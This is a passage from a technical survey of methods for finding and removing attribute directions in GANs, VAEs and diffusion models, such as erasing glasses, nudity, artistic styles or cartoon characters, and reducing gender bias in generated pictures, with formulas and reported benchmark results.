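Retraining takes far more computing than erasing an attribute from an existing model. Moon and colleagues erased an attribute from ProgGAN in about 10 minutes on four GPUs, while the retrained oracle took around three days on eight GPUs, more than 800 times as much computing. For VDVAE, the oracle took about two days on four GPUs. On MNIST, erasure took a minute on one GPU, compared with half an hour for retraining. These times exclude labelling the samples.

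Mandal and Gottwald compared Moon and colleagues' method with their own, UNO, on a VAE trained on CelebA, with "male" as the attribute to erase. At first, about 29% of generated faces were male. Moon and colleagues' method took 7.8 seconds on average to bring this below 2%, while UNO took 0.5 seconds. Picture quality was similar, with an FID of 172.9 for Moon and colleagues' method and 174.3 for UNO, both worse than the original VAE's 166.3.

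UNO continues training on the photographs the model should remember, without using a latent direction, and adds a penalty that pushes the weight changes for these photographs towards a right angle with those for the photographs it should forget. It therefore needs both sets of photographs, which a user with only the finished generator doesn't have. The speed comparison may also be unfair to the older method. Mandal and Gottwald set α to 3 for both MNIST and CelebA, though the original settings were 3 for MNIST and 300 for CelebA. They also found the direction by encoding labelled photographs, so they didn't test the version that relies on clicks on generated images.

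Neither method makes the VAE forget male faces completely. When briefly retrained on 20 male faces, both erased models learned to produce them faster than a model that had only ever trained on female faces, though Mandal and Gottwald ran this test once per model.

Tiwary and colleagues also start with generated images that a user has sorted, but they look for a direction among the generator's weights rather than its codes. They first fine-tune copies of StyleGAN2 on the pictures that show the attribute, until the copies produce little else. The difference between the copies' weights and the original's is a direction along which the attribute becomes more common, so moving the original's weights the opposite way should make it rarer. This reduced glasses by 92.80%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising from 5.3 to 23.70. When they used the method to remove fringes, the faces also lost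 female features.

The full method uses the direction less directly. It trains the original generator on the pictures without the attribute, using a discriminator in the usual way, and adds a penalty for weights that come close to those of the copies. For glasses, this gave an FID of only 9.66 and the 93.63% reduction reported above. Adding the penalty increased the reduction in hats from 84.68% to 94.40%.

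### Replacing the labelled samples with a text prompt

Every method so far needs someone or something to sort images. *Prompting Forgetting* (Nagasubramaniam, Karamchandani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Text-to-Unlearn, which needs only the name of the attribute, such as "purple hair", and applies it to StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. Sorting random samples would be a poor way to find purple hair, because few are likely to show it.

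The method borrows a component called a latent mapper from StyleCLIP, an earlier system for editing generated faces with text. The mapper M is a small network that receives a face's code w and outputs a change to it. It works in W+, a version of W in which each layer of the generator can receive a different vector. The edited code is

ŵ = w + δ · M(w),

where δ sets the size of the step. The researchers train a separate mapper for each prompt, using the CLIP network to judge how well the edited pictures match the text. After training on "purple hair", the mapper should turn the code of any face into the code of the same person with purple hair.

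The mapper produces matched pairs of pictures, with and without the attribute. Text-to-Unlearn takes eight random codes, generates the pictures before and after the edit, and converts them to vectors with CLIP's image encoder. It then subtracts the vectors of the unedited pictures from those of the edited ones and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction i for the attribute. This is in effect a mean difference, but it lies in CLIP's space, so it can't be added to a StyleGAN code. It can only be used to check whether a change in a picture goes the right way.

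Fine-tuning again uses a fixed generator and a trainable one. Both receive edited codes, which make the fixed generator draw purple hair every time. Let j be the CLIP vector of the trainable generator's picture minus that of the fixed generator's picture, scaled to length 1. The directional loss is

L_dir = 1 − cos(i, j),

which is zero when i and j point the same way. As printed, the formulas for i and j don't fit together. The direction i runs from faces without purple hair to faces with it, so aligning j with i would make the trainable generator add even more purple. The accompanying explanation and the results leave no doubt that the researchers intended the opposite, so i should run from the edited pictures to the unedited ones.

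Two further losses keep the trainable generator's picture close to the fixed generator's. LPIPS compares the two pictures by their features in a recognition network, and an identity loss compares the faces using ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Fine-tuning changes only some of the generator's layers and leaves the mapping network fixed.

This differs from Moon and colleagues' approach in two ways that affect how to interpret the result. The generator has no target picture to copy, only a direction in which the picture should change. The method also has no reconstruction loss for ordinary codes, because every training picture comes from an edited code, so nothing in the loss directly penalizes the generator for changing how it draws random faces.

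### The degree of unlearning

Counting purple-haired faces would require a classifier for every prompt, so Nagasubramaniam and colleagues score pictures with models that handle both images and text. One of their scores, VQAScore, is the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows the attribute. They compute three sets of scores: B for 1,000 edited codes before the erasure, A for 1,000 after it, and R for 1,000 random faces. The degree of unlearning is

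γ = W₁(A, B) / W₁(B, R),

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that scores must move to turn one set into the other. For example, if every edited picture scored 0.8 before the erasure and 0.2 after it, and random faces scored 0.1, then γ would be 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. A value of 0 means that the scores haven't changed, and a value near 1 means that they have moved about as far as the gap between purple-haired and random faces.

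The measure shows only how far the scores moved. It doesn't show where they ended up or whether the pictures still look like faces, so a generator that produced noise could do well on it.

The researchers tested nine prompts with three scoring models. They also repeated the test on 1,000 real photographs from CelebA-HQ, which they encoded as StyleGAN codes. The table shows γ for four of the prompts, with the scoring models in the order CLIP-FlanT5, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2.

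| Prompt | γ for generated faces | γ for encoded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Purple hair | 0.74, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.88, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Spectacles | 0.73, 0.87, 0.84 | 0.55, 0.64, 0.29 |
| Makeup | 0.89, 0.86, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.62 |
| Bobcut hairstyle | 0.70, 0.39, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.56, 0.66 |

Results for purple hair are fairly consistent, but the erasure score for the bobcut varies with the scoring model, from about 0.4 for two models to 0.70 for the third. Erasure removes spectacles much more reliably from generated faces than from encoded photographs. This is a weakness if the goal is to stop people from editing photographs of real faces, because the attribute may survive there.

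For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned StyleGAN2 without a direction, training it only to make its pictures match the prompt as little as possible according to CLIP. On generated faces, this gave a γ under CLIP-FlanT5 of only 0.03 for spectacles, but 0.69 for the bobcut, almost as good as Text-to-Unlearn. More training with the simpler method distorts the faces. After 800 steps on the prompt "angry", its FID was 49.1, against 6.98 for Text-to-Unlearn. The direction evidently keeps the training from damaging the pictures, and the low FID is also the best evidence that random faces stay intact without a reconstruction loss. But the simpler method is a weak baseline, and the paper doesn't compare Text-to-Unlearn with Moon and colleagues' method on the same generator.

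Side effects appear small for the attributes tested. Erasing any one of purple hair, spectacles, a surprised expression or an afro changed the average VQAScore for each of the other three by at most 1.2%, while the score for the erased attribute fell by between 20% (surprise) and 60% (purple hair). However, these four attributes are largely unrelated, and the test didn't include pairs that often occur together in photographs, such as glasses and age.

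In one example, a new mapper trained on "purple hair" after the erasure couldn't bring the colour back, while an existing mapper for a different edit still worked. Training a new mapper is a harder test than reusing the old purple-hair one, but the paper shows the result for only a few pictures.

Text-to-Unlearn requires no labels, but the researchers chose the mapper's step size by hand for different prompts, from 0.1 for purple hair to 0.9 for spectacles, and decided which groups of layers each mapper could alter. They acknowledge that the method also inherits CLIP's limits. It can't erase what CLIP doesn't recognise, and CLIP's social biases may affect what else disappears with the attribute. A user who instead clicks on pictures can identify a feature that has no name, as long as the generator produces it often enough for the user to find examples.

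Text-to-Unlearn can also erase a person whose name CLIP associates with their face. The fine-tuning then pushes the picture towards the generator's average face, because preserving the rest of the face would preserve the identity. The ArcFace similarity between the face before and after erasure (lower is better) was 0.2 for Taylor Swift, 0.3 for Donald Trump and 0.5 for the rapper Tupac Shakur, compared with 0.38, 0.82 and 0.88 for the simpler method. Erasing someone who isn't famous requires a photograph instead of a prompt. *LEGATO* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the face generator EG3D so that the latent code of one pictured person no longer reproduces that person.

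## How are directions found in diffusion models?

In a GAN, one vector determines the picture, so it is clear which numbers to compare between positive and negative samples. A diffusion model has no such vector, since it builds a picture over many denoising steps and computes new activations at each one. To find a direction by subtracting one average from another, researchers must therefore choose which activations to average and from which steps.

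### The starting noise

The closest equivalent of a GAN's code is the starting noise, x_T. The standard sampling procedure, DDPM, also adds fresh noise at every step, so x_T alone doesn't determine the picture. A deterministic variant, DDIM, adds none, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. One could therefore label the pictures and compute the difference between the mean starting noise of those with the attribute and those without it, just as in a GAN's Z space.

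But many steps separate this noise from the finished picture. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that the noisy images at these steps form a curved space, where a direction must be changed considerably after each small move along it. The activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net form a much flatter space, where one fixed direction is more likely to work everywhere.

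### What the h-space offers

Kwon and colleagues call these activations, taken over all steps, the h-space. In a model that generates faces at 256 × 256 pixels, the picture has 196,608 numbers, while the narrowest layer has 32,768 per step, in an 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels.

Kwon and colleagues claim that this space has four properties. Homogeneity means that an offset has the same effect on every image. Linearity means that an offset's effect grows with its length and that the effects of different offsets add up. Robustness means that small arbitrary offsets do little harm, and consistency across timesteps means that an offset has a similar effect at different steps. They tested three network designs on pictures of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. They found the offsets by optimisation, using CLIP to measure how well the edited picture matched a written description.

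Their way of applying an offset is unusual, and the arithmetic of a denoising step explains why. If ε is the noise that the network predicts at step t, a DDIM step computes

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P + D,

where P = (x_t − √(1−α_t) · ε) / √α_t is the network's current guess at the clean picture, and D = √(1−α_{t−1}) · ε puts some of the noise back. Suppose that α_t is 0.50, α_{t−1} is 0.52, and an offset changes the predicted noise by Δε. The first term then falls by 0.721 · Δε and the second rises by 0.693 · Δε, so the two changes almost cancel. Kwon and colleagues' asymmetric reverse process avoids this by using the offset only for P and computing D from the original activations. This requires running the U-Net twice per step. Haas and colleagues found that the asymmetric process amplifies the edits but that offsets also work without it, so they applied theirs to both terms and ran the network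 once.

The asymmetric process is still in use. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes it in three phases: the early steps include the offset, the middle steps run normally, and the last steps add a little random noise.

Park and colleagues provide further evidence for homogeneity. They computed the most influential directions for each of 100 samples at the first denoising step, and found that the leading directions in one sample matched those in the others far more closely than chance would produce. At later steps, the influence was spread over many directions, which makes it harder to define one that works for every image.

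Unlike a GAN's latent space, the h-space also misses some of the information, which Schaerf points out bypasses the bottleneck through the skip connections. In work on removing haze from photographs, *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced the h-space activations of clear images with those of hazy ones, and the network's output hardly changed. By contrast, Haas and colleagues' swap between two faces changed the person's apparent gender. Haze may be a feature that the skip connections carry.

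*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that works by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space at every noise level tested. A style can therefore be recognised from the activations there, but only an intervention can show whether changing those activations changes the style.

### Labelled faces and a mean difference

Haas and colleagues applied the GAN method to the h-space. They generated faces with a diffusion model trained on CelebA and saved the bottleneck activations at every denoising step. A classifier scored each face for CelebA's 40 attributes, and a second network estimated head pose. For each attribute, the highest-scoring faces became the positive samples and the lowest-scoring faces the negative ones. The difference between the two groups' mean activations contains a separate offset for each step.

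The same subtraction works with the starting noise, so Haas and colleagues compared the two spaces by computing a direction for smiling in each, using between 1 and 200 examples. In the h-space, the direction settled after a few examples. The starting noise required more than 200 to give a similar result. One likely reason is that the 196,608 numbers in the noise are independent, and each adds an accidental difference that only averaging can reduce. The comparison covers a single attribute and relies on looking at the edited pictures, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is for glasses or hats.

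The method also produced directions for head rotation, gender, age and eyeglasses, though the glasses direction also changed people's apparent age. Haas and colleagues added four directions to the same face one after another, changing its expression, pose, age and glasses, which supports the claim that the directions' effects add up. Like InterFaceGAN, the method can only find directions for attributes that have a classifier.

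### Directions without a classifier

Haas and colleagues also looked for directions without labels. Their simpler approach applies principal component analysis to the activations of random samples, separately at each step. It then joins the first components from all steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Several of the combined directions had a clear meaning, including pose, smile, gender and age, although the procedure doesn't guarantee that a given component stands for the same attribute at every step. Random directions of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones spoiled it.

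Except for the smile, these components changed the whole face. To find smaller changes, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in the predicted noise changes when each bottleneck activation changes slightly. A small offset d changes the prediction by J·d, and the directions with the largest effect are the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ. SeFa performs the same calculation on a GAN's weight matrix, but J is different for every picture and step. For the CelebA model, J would have more than 6 billion entries, so the researchers computed the eigenvectors by repeated multiplication without storing the table.

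The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Although each came from one picture, it had a similar effect on other faces. A user can also mark a region, such as the eyes, and search only for directions that change that region.

As with the unsupervised methods for GANs, someone has to name the attribute that each direction changes, and there may be no direction for eyeglasses. Haas and colleagues also found that principal components were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms than for faces, which all have the same layout.

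*Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) argues that directions found from samples depend on which images the researchers sampled. To avoid this, it extends SeFa's idea to diffusion models and computes directions from the weights of the model's self-attention layers. These directions are still not labeled with the attributes they change.

### Learning what a prompt leaves out

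Text-to-image models let researchers choose the attribute in advance without a classifier. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to make the samples and to find the direction.

To find a direction for "female", they first generate pictures from the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then add noise to these pictures and have the model predict the noise, but with the prompt "a photo of a face". The model's weights stay fixed. The only thing that training can change is a vector c, which the method adds to the bottleneck activations. In symbols, it looks for

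c* = the c that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y⁻, c)‖²,

where x_t is a picture made with the full prompt and mixed with the noise ε, y⁻ is the prompt without "female", and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The shortened prompt no longer says that the face is female, so the prediction improves if c supplies this information.

The same vector c is used for every picture, so it can't memorise each one. Suppose, as a simplification, that c changes the prediction by J·c, with the same J for every picture, and let r be the prediction error for one picture when c is zero. The average of ‖r − J·c‖² is smallest when J·c is as close as possible to the average of r. Details that vary from picture to picture cancel in this average, much as they do in a mean difference, leaving what the pictures have in common. If most of the faces also have long hair or make-up, c will include these too.

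Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, where c has 81,920 numbers, and applied the same c at every denoising step. For their fairness experiments, they trained each vector for 10,000 steps on 1,000 generated images. This makes their method much slower for each new concept than taking a mean difference, which needs no training. The advantage of training is that it optimises the effect of c on the model's predictions, whereas a mean difference only measures how the activations differ.

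### Why "anti-sexual" is not the opposite of "sexual"

To erase an attribute, Li and colleagues learned a separate vector for its absence instead of finding the attribute's direction and reversing the sign. For sexual content, they generated pictures from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, which pushes each denoising step away from what that word would produce. They then trained the vector to reconstruct these pictures from "a gorgeous person" without the negative prompt. Using a negative prompt meant they did not have to list everything that might count as the opposite of sexual content, such as "dressed" or "clothes".

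Li and colleagues compared reversing the "sexual" vector with adding the "anti-sexual" vector on 931 prompts from the sexual category of I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model produced inappropriate pictures 37.5% of the time. Reversing the "sexual" vector reduced this to 29.8%, and adding the "anti-sexual" vector reduced it to 21.7%. They suggest that reversing a vector moves the activations into a region for which the vector was never trained.

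The comparison uses each vector at its learned length, multiplied by −1 or +1, so some of the gap could come from differences in strength rather than direction. A longer reversed vector might have worked better, though with some loss of image quality. Still, the result suggests that a direction found by adding an attribute may not work equally well when subtracted to remove it.

For the full I2P collection of 4,703 prompts, the researchers added an "anti-violence" vector to the "anti-sexual" one, which reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 41% to 27%. Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that uses text to steer each step away from unsafe content, did better by itself, at 20%. Combining it with the vectors gave 16%, so the vectors evidently prevent some inappropriate pictures that Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't. The vectors also reduced the share from 32% to 27% for a model that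 an earlier method had fine-tuned to remove nudity.

The vectors slightly worsened ordinary pictures. FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98, and the CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 31.03. Li and colleagues also learned vectors for the other five I2P categories, such as hate and self-harm. Adding more of these vectors removed more unwanted content but made the pictures worse and less faithful to their prompts.

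### A test of "the same effect on every image"

Li and colleagues' fairness experiments test whether a direction learned in one context works in another. They learned "male" and "female" vectors from pictures of "a person", then generated pictures of 36 professions, adding one of the two vectors at random each time. If the vectors had the same effect for every profession, about half of the pictures of each would show women.

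Their measure, the deviation ratio, is 0 when all groups are equally common and 1 when only one group appears. For two genders, 0.68 corresponds to a split of 84 to 16, and 0.17 to a split of about 58 to 42. The table shows averages over all professions, based on pictures classified by CLIP. UCE edits the model's weights to remove the bias from one word at a time. The harder prompts add the word "successful", as in "a successful doctor".

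| Attribute and prompts | Stable Diffusion | UCE | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The two methods perform about equally well on the plain prompts. UCE does much worse with the extra word because nobody had corrected the model's associations with it, while the h-space vectors hardly depend on the wording.

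The vectors worked less well for some professions than the averages suggest. The gender deviation fell from 0.92 to 0.00 for doctors, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers. A deviation of 0.80 means that one gender, presumably men, made up 90% of the pictures. Since half of the pictures received the "female" vector, at most about one in five of those can have shown a woman. The vectors also had limited success with hairdressers (0.92 to 0.72), housekeepers (0.96 to 0.66) and nurses (1.00 to 0.62). The model seems to associate these professions with a gender too strongly for an offset of fixed length to overcome. Homogeneity is therefore an approximation that fails when the prompt strongly implies the opposite of the intended change, and an eyeglasses vector could similarly fail on a prompt that strongly implies glasses.

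Li and colleagues also tested whether the effects of different vectors add up. When they combined gender vectors with age vectors, the average gender deviation was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for gender vectors alone. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) later used the same method, along with a similar vector added to the encoded prompt, to obtain combinations of concepts that a prompt alone fails to produce.

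### Pairs of prompts

One can also skip the training and compute a mean difference from prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a man, baroque style". They generate a picture from each and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. For each layer i and step t, they average the output over all patches of the picture and over all pairs, and then subtract:

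s_it = average with the concept − average without it.

A model with N of these layers and T steps therefore has N × T directions for each concept. The researchers scale each direction so that its dot product with an activation gives the projection, which requires a length of 1. However, their printed formula divides the vector by the square of its length, which produces a length of 1 only if the vector already had that length.

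Averaging over patches discards the position of the concept, so a hat that appears in different places still gives one direction. It also weakens the signal from small objects. If a pair of glasses affects 2% of the patches and leaves the others unchanged, the average difference is 2% as large as the difference within those patches. Scaling the vector restores its length but also enlarges any accidental differences from the other 98% by the same factor.

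Gaintseva and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues' method for being tied to one architecture and giving imprecise control. Their own method works on any model that receives its prompt through cross-attention. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL, the transformer-based Sana, and faster versions of these models. *EquiSteer* (2026) has since used the same directions to balance social groups in generated pictures.

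### What a prompt adds without being asked

Prompts supply pictures of attributes that are rare in random samples, such as purple hair. They also serve as labels, so nobody has to sort the pictures or train a classifier.

But the label now describes the prompt, which the image may not match. Li and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion fails to draw "an elephant wearing glasses" correctly, so a positive sample may lack the attribute. A negative sample may have it, because the prompt "a photo of a person" can produce someone wearing glasses.

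If these mismatches are the only problem, they shorten the direction without changing where it points, as random labelling errors do. Suppose glasses add roughly the same vector m to the activations whenever they appear. If they appear in 90% of the pictures from prompts that mention them and in 30% of those from prompts that don't, the difference between the two means includes 0.9·m − 0.3·m = 0.6·m.

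Other traits correlated with the word are more harmful. If mentioning glasses also raises the share of grey-haired people from 20% to 50%, and grey hair adds a vector u, the mean difference becomes 0.6·m + 0.3·u. Using more prompt pairs won't remove the 0.3·u term, because it isn't sampling noise.

White's blurred photographs avoided this problem because his software changed only the sharpness. Adding a word to a generator's prompt can change the entire picture, even if both members of a pair start from the same noise. *SCALEX* reports that adding a gender can also change the style, background and apparent age. Traits that appear only occasionally cancel out over many starting noises, while *SCALEX* treats those that appear consistently as associations the model has learned. These associations are the findings in a study of stereotypes, but they are errors in a direction used for erasure.

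### Large-scale analysis of the h-space

*SCALEX* was designed for such studies and finds directions in the h-space quickly, without training on the concept. Activations from a single run of an ordinary diffusion model are noisy and change from step to step. *SCALEX* therefore adds a small set of weights that turn the model into a latent consistency model, which predicts the finished picture in one step. It records only the bottleneck activations from this first prediction. Each prompt takes about 1.1 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.3 seconds with SDXL.

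Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman" gives a gender direction. Adding it to pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist turned all three into women. The directions also worked in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the evidence is a few example pictures.

*SCALEX* also measures how close a neutral prompt, such as one about a pilot, lies to its male and female versions, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the neutral prompts for pilots were much closer to the male version, by 0.047, and only 1.7% of the resulting pictures showed women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and 58% of the pictures showed women. A larger gap didn't always mean fewer women. Doctors were closer to the male version by 0.017 and chefs by 0.014, yet 45% of the doctors pictured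 were women, compared with only 12% of the chefs.

Two reasonable ways to word the prompts can also give noticeably different directions. Results for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" had a correlation of 0.86 with results for "a doctor who is a man" and "a doctor who is a woman", but only 0.66 in SDXL, the newer model. Using first names instead gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.62, and *SCALEX* attributes the difference to the age and cultural background that names imply.

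The speed allows much larger surveys. *SCALEX* mapped 24,700 captions of food pictures and grouped those with similar activations. Many of the groups corresponded to dishes such as soups and pies, but one contained food on square plates and another food on rectangular plates, although nobody had thought to ask for a direction for plate shape. Another map covered 500,000 captions from LAION, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web.

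### Models without a bottleneck

All of the h-space work depends on a U-Net, and *SCALEX* leaves transformers to future research. A diffusion transformer splits the picture into a sequence of patches and passes them through a stack of similar, equally wide blocks. *FluxSpace* (2024) noted that nobody had yet found semantic directions in transformers trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and proposed a way to find them.

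Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) showed in *SHIFT* that a plain mean difference works in such a model, the 12-billion-parameter transformer FLUX.1. It has no separate cross-attention layers either, so Gaintseva and colleagues' method doesn't apply directly. In its early blocks, the prompt and the picture form two streams of vectors that exchange information in a joint attention step. Konovalova and colleagues look for the direction in the text stream.

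One method uses 20 pairs of prompts for an object and 135 for nudity. Each pair consists of a neutral prompt and the same prompt with the concept added at the end. Generation starts from the same noise for both prompts, so that random variation doesn't affect the difference between them. The method then averages the differences at each position in the prompt to get a separate direction for each position.

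Konovalova and colleagues compute the direction from a block's complete output. A block takes in a state X and adds an update R, so its output is X⁺ + R⁺ for the prompt with the concept and X⁻ + R⁻ for the neutral prompt. Adding only the difference between the two updates to the neutral prompt's output would give X⁻ + R⁺, which lacks the difference X⁺ − X⁻ that earlier parts of the model produced. In a test on nudity, directions from the complete output left 85 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 97 for directions from the attention step, and picture quality was better.

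A direction from the first denoising step reportedly works about as well at all later steps as directions computed separately for each. Kwon and colleagues claimed similar consistency for the h-space. Directions also transfer between versions of the model, from FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs only 4 steps, to FLUX.1 [dev], which needs 28. On the I2P prompts, the original [dev] model produced 605 detections. Its own directions reduced this to 152, and directions from [schnell] reduced it to 156.

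Small attributes were harder to erase. At the greatest strength tested in [schnell], the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93.2% to 52.2%, hats from 90.0% to 47.8% and smiles from 71.8% to 47.4%, by a manual count. The rest of the picture also changed. For glasses, the FID between the original and altered pictures rose from 57 at the lowest strength to 104 at the highest. Konovalova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet confine the change to the part of the picture that shows the attribute.

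## How is a direction removed from a diffusion model?

After finding a direction, researchers can subtract it from the activations each time the model makes a picture, or change the weights once so that no subtraction is needed. The better choice depends largely on who runs the model.

### Subtracting the direction from each patch

CASteer, the steering method of Gaintseva and colleagues, changes the vector c that each cross-attention layer produces for a patch to

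c′ = c − b · max(f·c, 0) · f,

where f is the concept's direction at that layer and denoising step, scaled to length 1, and b sets the strength. The "max", which Gaintseva and colleagues call clipping, leaves a patch alone if its projection f·c is negative.

Take the numbers from the earlier toy example, f = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (1, 2), with a projection of 2.2.

- With b = 1, c′ = (1 − 1.32, 2 − 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24), and the projection is 0.
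- With b = 2, c′ = (1 − 2.64, 2 − 3.52) = (−1.64, −1.52), and the projection is −2.2.

The original vector has a length of 2.24. Setting b = 1 removes its component along the direction and shrinks it to 0.4, while b = 2 reflects the vector and keeps its length at 2.24. Gaintseva and colleagues chose b = 2 for this reason. The shrinkage with b = 1 is extreme in this two-dimensional example and should be milder in a real layer, where one direction usually accounts for much less of a vector's length.

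Their experiments also favour b = 2. They ran SDXL on the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. The original model produced 282 detections, compared with 89 for b = 1 and 26 for b = 2. A projection of zero evidently doesn't mean the concept is absent, possibly because activations needn't be centred on zero, so pictures without nudity may typically project well below zero.

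Clipping matters more as b grows. A patch with c = (1, −1.5) has a projection of −0.6. Without clipping, b = 2 would change this to +0.6 and b = 4 would change it to +1.8, adding the concept to a patch that didn't have it. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect this happened in the Sana model, where unclipped steering left 9 detections at b = 2 but 21 at b = 4. With clipping, there were 2 at both settings.

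Subtracting a fixed multiple of f from every patch erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 less effectively than subtracting in proportion to each patch's projection onto f. The fixed amount lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 78.5 to 72.7, while the proportional amount lowered it to 45.8. The fixed amount also did more damage to pictures of Mickey Mouse. Their FID from the original model's pictures was 141, compared with 93 for proportional subtraction.

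CASteer's best result is for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where detections fell from 646 to 7. It did little harm to pictures made from ordinary captions. Their FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02, and their CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09. Raising b to 4 worsened the FID to 36.5 in this model but had no such effect in SDXL. When Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the nudity test in *RASteer* to compare CASteer with their own variant, CASteer reduced detections from 612 to 24. That left more detections than Gaintseva and colleagues reported but was still a reduction of 96%. CASteer was less effective on seven kinds of harmful content together, where it reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 48.9% to 25.6%. Receler, an earlier fine-tuning method, had reached 27.0%.

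Erasing a character with CASteer also considerably changes characters that resemble it. After CASteer erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey was 89.6. DoCo, which fine-tunes the model, erased Snoopy about as well, but the FID for Mickey was only 31.1. However, DoCo often fails when a prompt describes a character without naming it. After DoCo was used to erase Mickey, the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" still produced him, whereas CASteer usually prevented this. In a user study with such indirect prompts, participants judged that CASteer removed Mickey better in 84% of comparisons with SPM, a method that adds small trained modules to the model. They judged SPM better in 2%.

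Steering a single layer has almost no effect. Steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, but it left more of Snoopy than steering every layer did (a CLIP score of 57.2 against 48.7). It also changed Mickey less, with an FID of 44 instead of 69. Steering the late layers therefore seems to be enough to remove surface and brushwork, but not a character's shape.

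Gaintseva and colleagues computed the directions for a character from 50 pairs of prompts, which took 7 minutes on one graphics card. For an abstract concept such as nudity, they used 210 pairs, which took 28 minutes. They computed the directions with SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one denoising step, and reused them at every step of SDXL.

Having one direction per layer also makes it possible to build the subtraction into the weights. The last operation in each of SDXL's cross-attention layers multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, so c = W·h. Without clipping, the steered output is

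c′ = (I − b·f·fᵀ) · W · h,

where I is the identity matrix. One can multiply the first two matrices in advance and store the result in place of W, after which the model runs at its original speed. This is impossible with clipping, since the sign of the projection depends on the patch.

### Projecting the value vectors

A cross-attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Each patch receives a weighted mixture of the values, and the keys determine the weights. CASteer edits this mixture. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) introduced AdaVD, which edits the values before they are mixed.

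Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, write AdaVD's update as

v′ = v − g · (t·v / t·t) · t,

where v is a token's value and t is the value that the target's name produces at the same position. If g is 1, this removes everything that v has in common with t. The factor g is a smooth gate:

g = s / (1 + exp(−p · (cos(t, v) − ε))).

The cosine measures how closely v points in the direction of t. The gate is half open when the cosine equals ε, p sets how sharply it opens, and s is the strength when it is fully open. For example, with s = 1, p = 20 and ε = 0.5, a token with a cosine of 0.3 loses 2% of its component along t, and a token with a cosine of 0.7 loses 98%. CASteer's clipping instead acts on every positive projection, however small.

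AdaVD needs the gate because it takes t straight from the target's name rather than from a difference between two averages. This saves time, since no pictures have to be sampled, but it leaves no negative samples to subtract, so t also contains whatever "Snoopy" has in common with other cartoon characters. Without the gate, the projection would weaken all of them.

In the comparison by Upman and colleagues, AdaVD lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.51 to 20.28 and changed Mickey little (FID 5.72). SPM erased less of Snoopy (CLIP score 23.89) and changed Mickey more (FID 33.06). CASteer wasn't included, but in a separate test by Gaintseva and colleagues it changed Mickey about four times as much as SPM did. The two tests use different settings, but together they suggest that AdaVD's gated value projection disturbs similar characters far less than CASteer does.

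The likely drawback is that erasure depends more on the prompt's wording. The gate opens only for tokens whose values resemble those of the target's name, so "a mouse from Disneyland" might not open it. No theory yet explains how the projections accumulate over many layers, and the AdaVD paper lists this as future work. CARE, the method from Upman and colleagues, keeps the gate and changes only the direction.

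### Changing the weights in one calculation

A layer computes keys and values by multiplying each token's text vector by a matrix. Changing that matrix makes the erasure permanent. UCE, the weight-editing method that did well on plain prompts in the fairness tests, uses a formula to compute a new matrix W without training. With W, the target's text vector u should give the output that a neutral substitute u* used to give, and retained concepts should give the same outputs as before. The formula minimizes the total squared error from these intended outputs.

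The smallest total error can still leave an error on every concept, just as a best-fit line may miss every data point. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), prove that if a retained concept's vector overlaps with the target's, in a sense that takes the whole list of vectors into account, then UCE must change its output too. They therefore make preservation a strict condition. Starting with the original matrix W₀, their method works as follows:

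1. Choose some safe concepts and project u onto the space that their vectors span. The result is the substitute u*, the part of the target that the safe concepts can account for.
2. Find r, the part of u at right angles to the vectors of all retained concepts.
3. Set W = W₀ + W₀·(u* − u)·rᵀ / (r·r).

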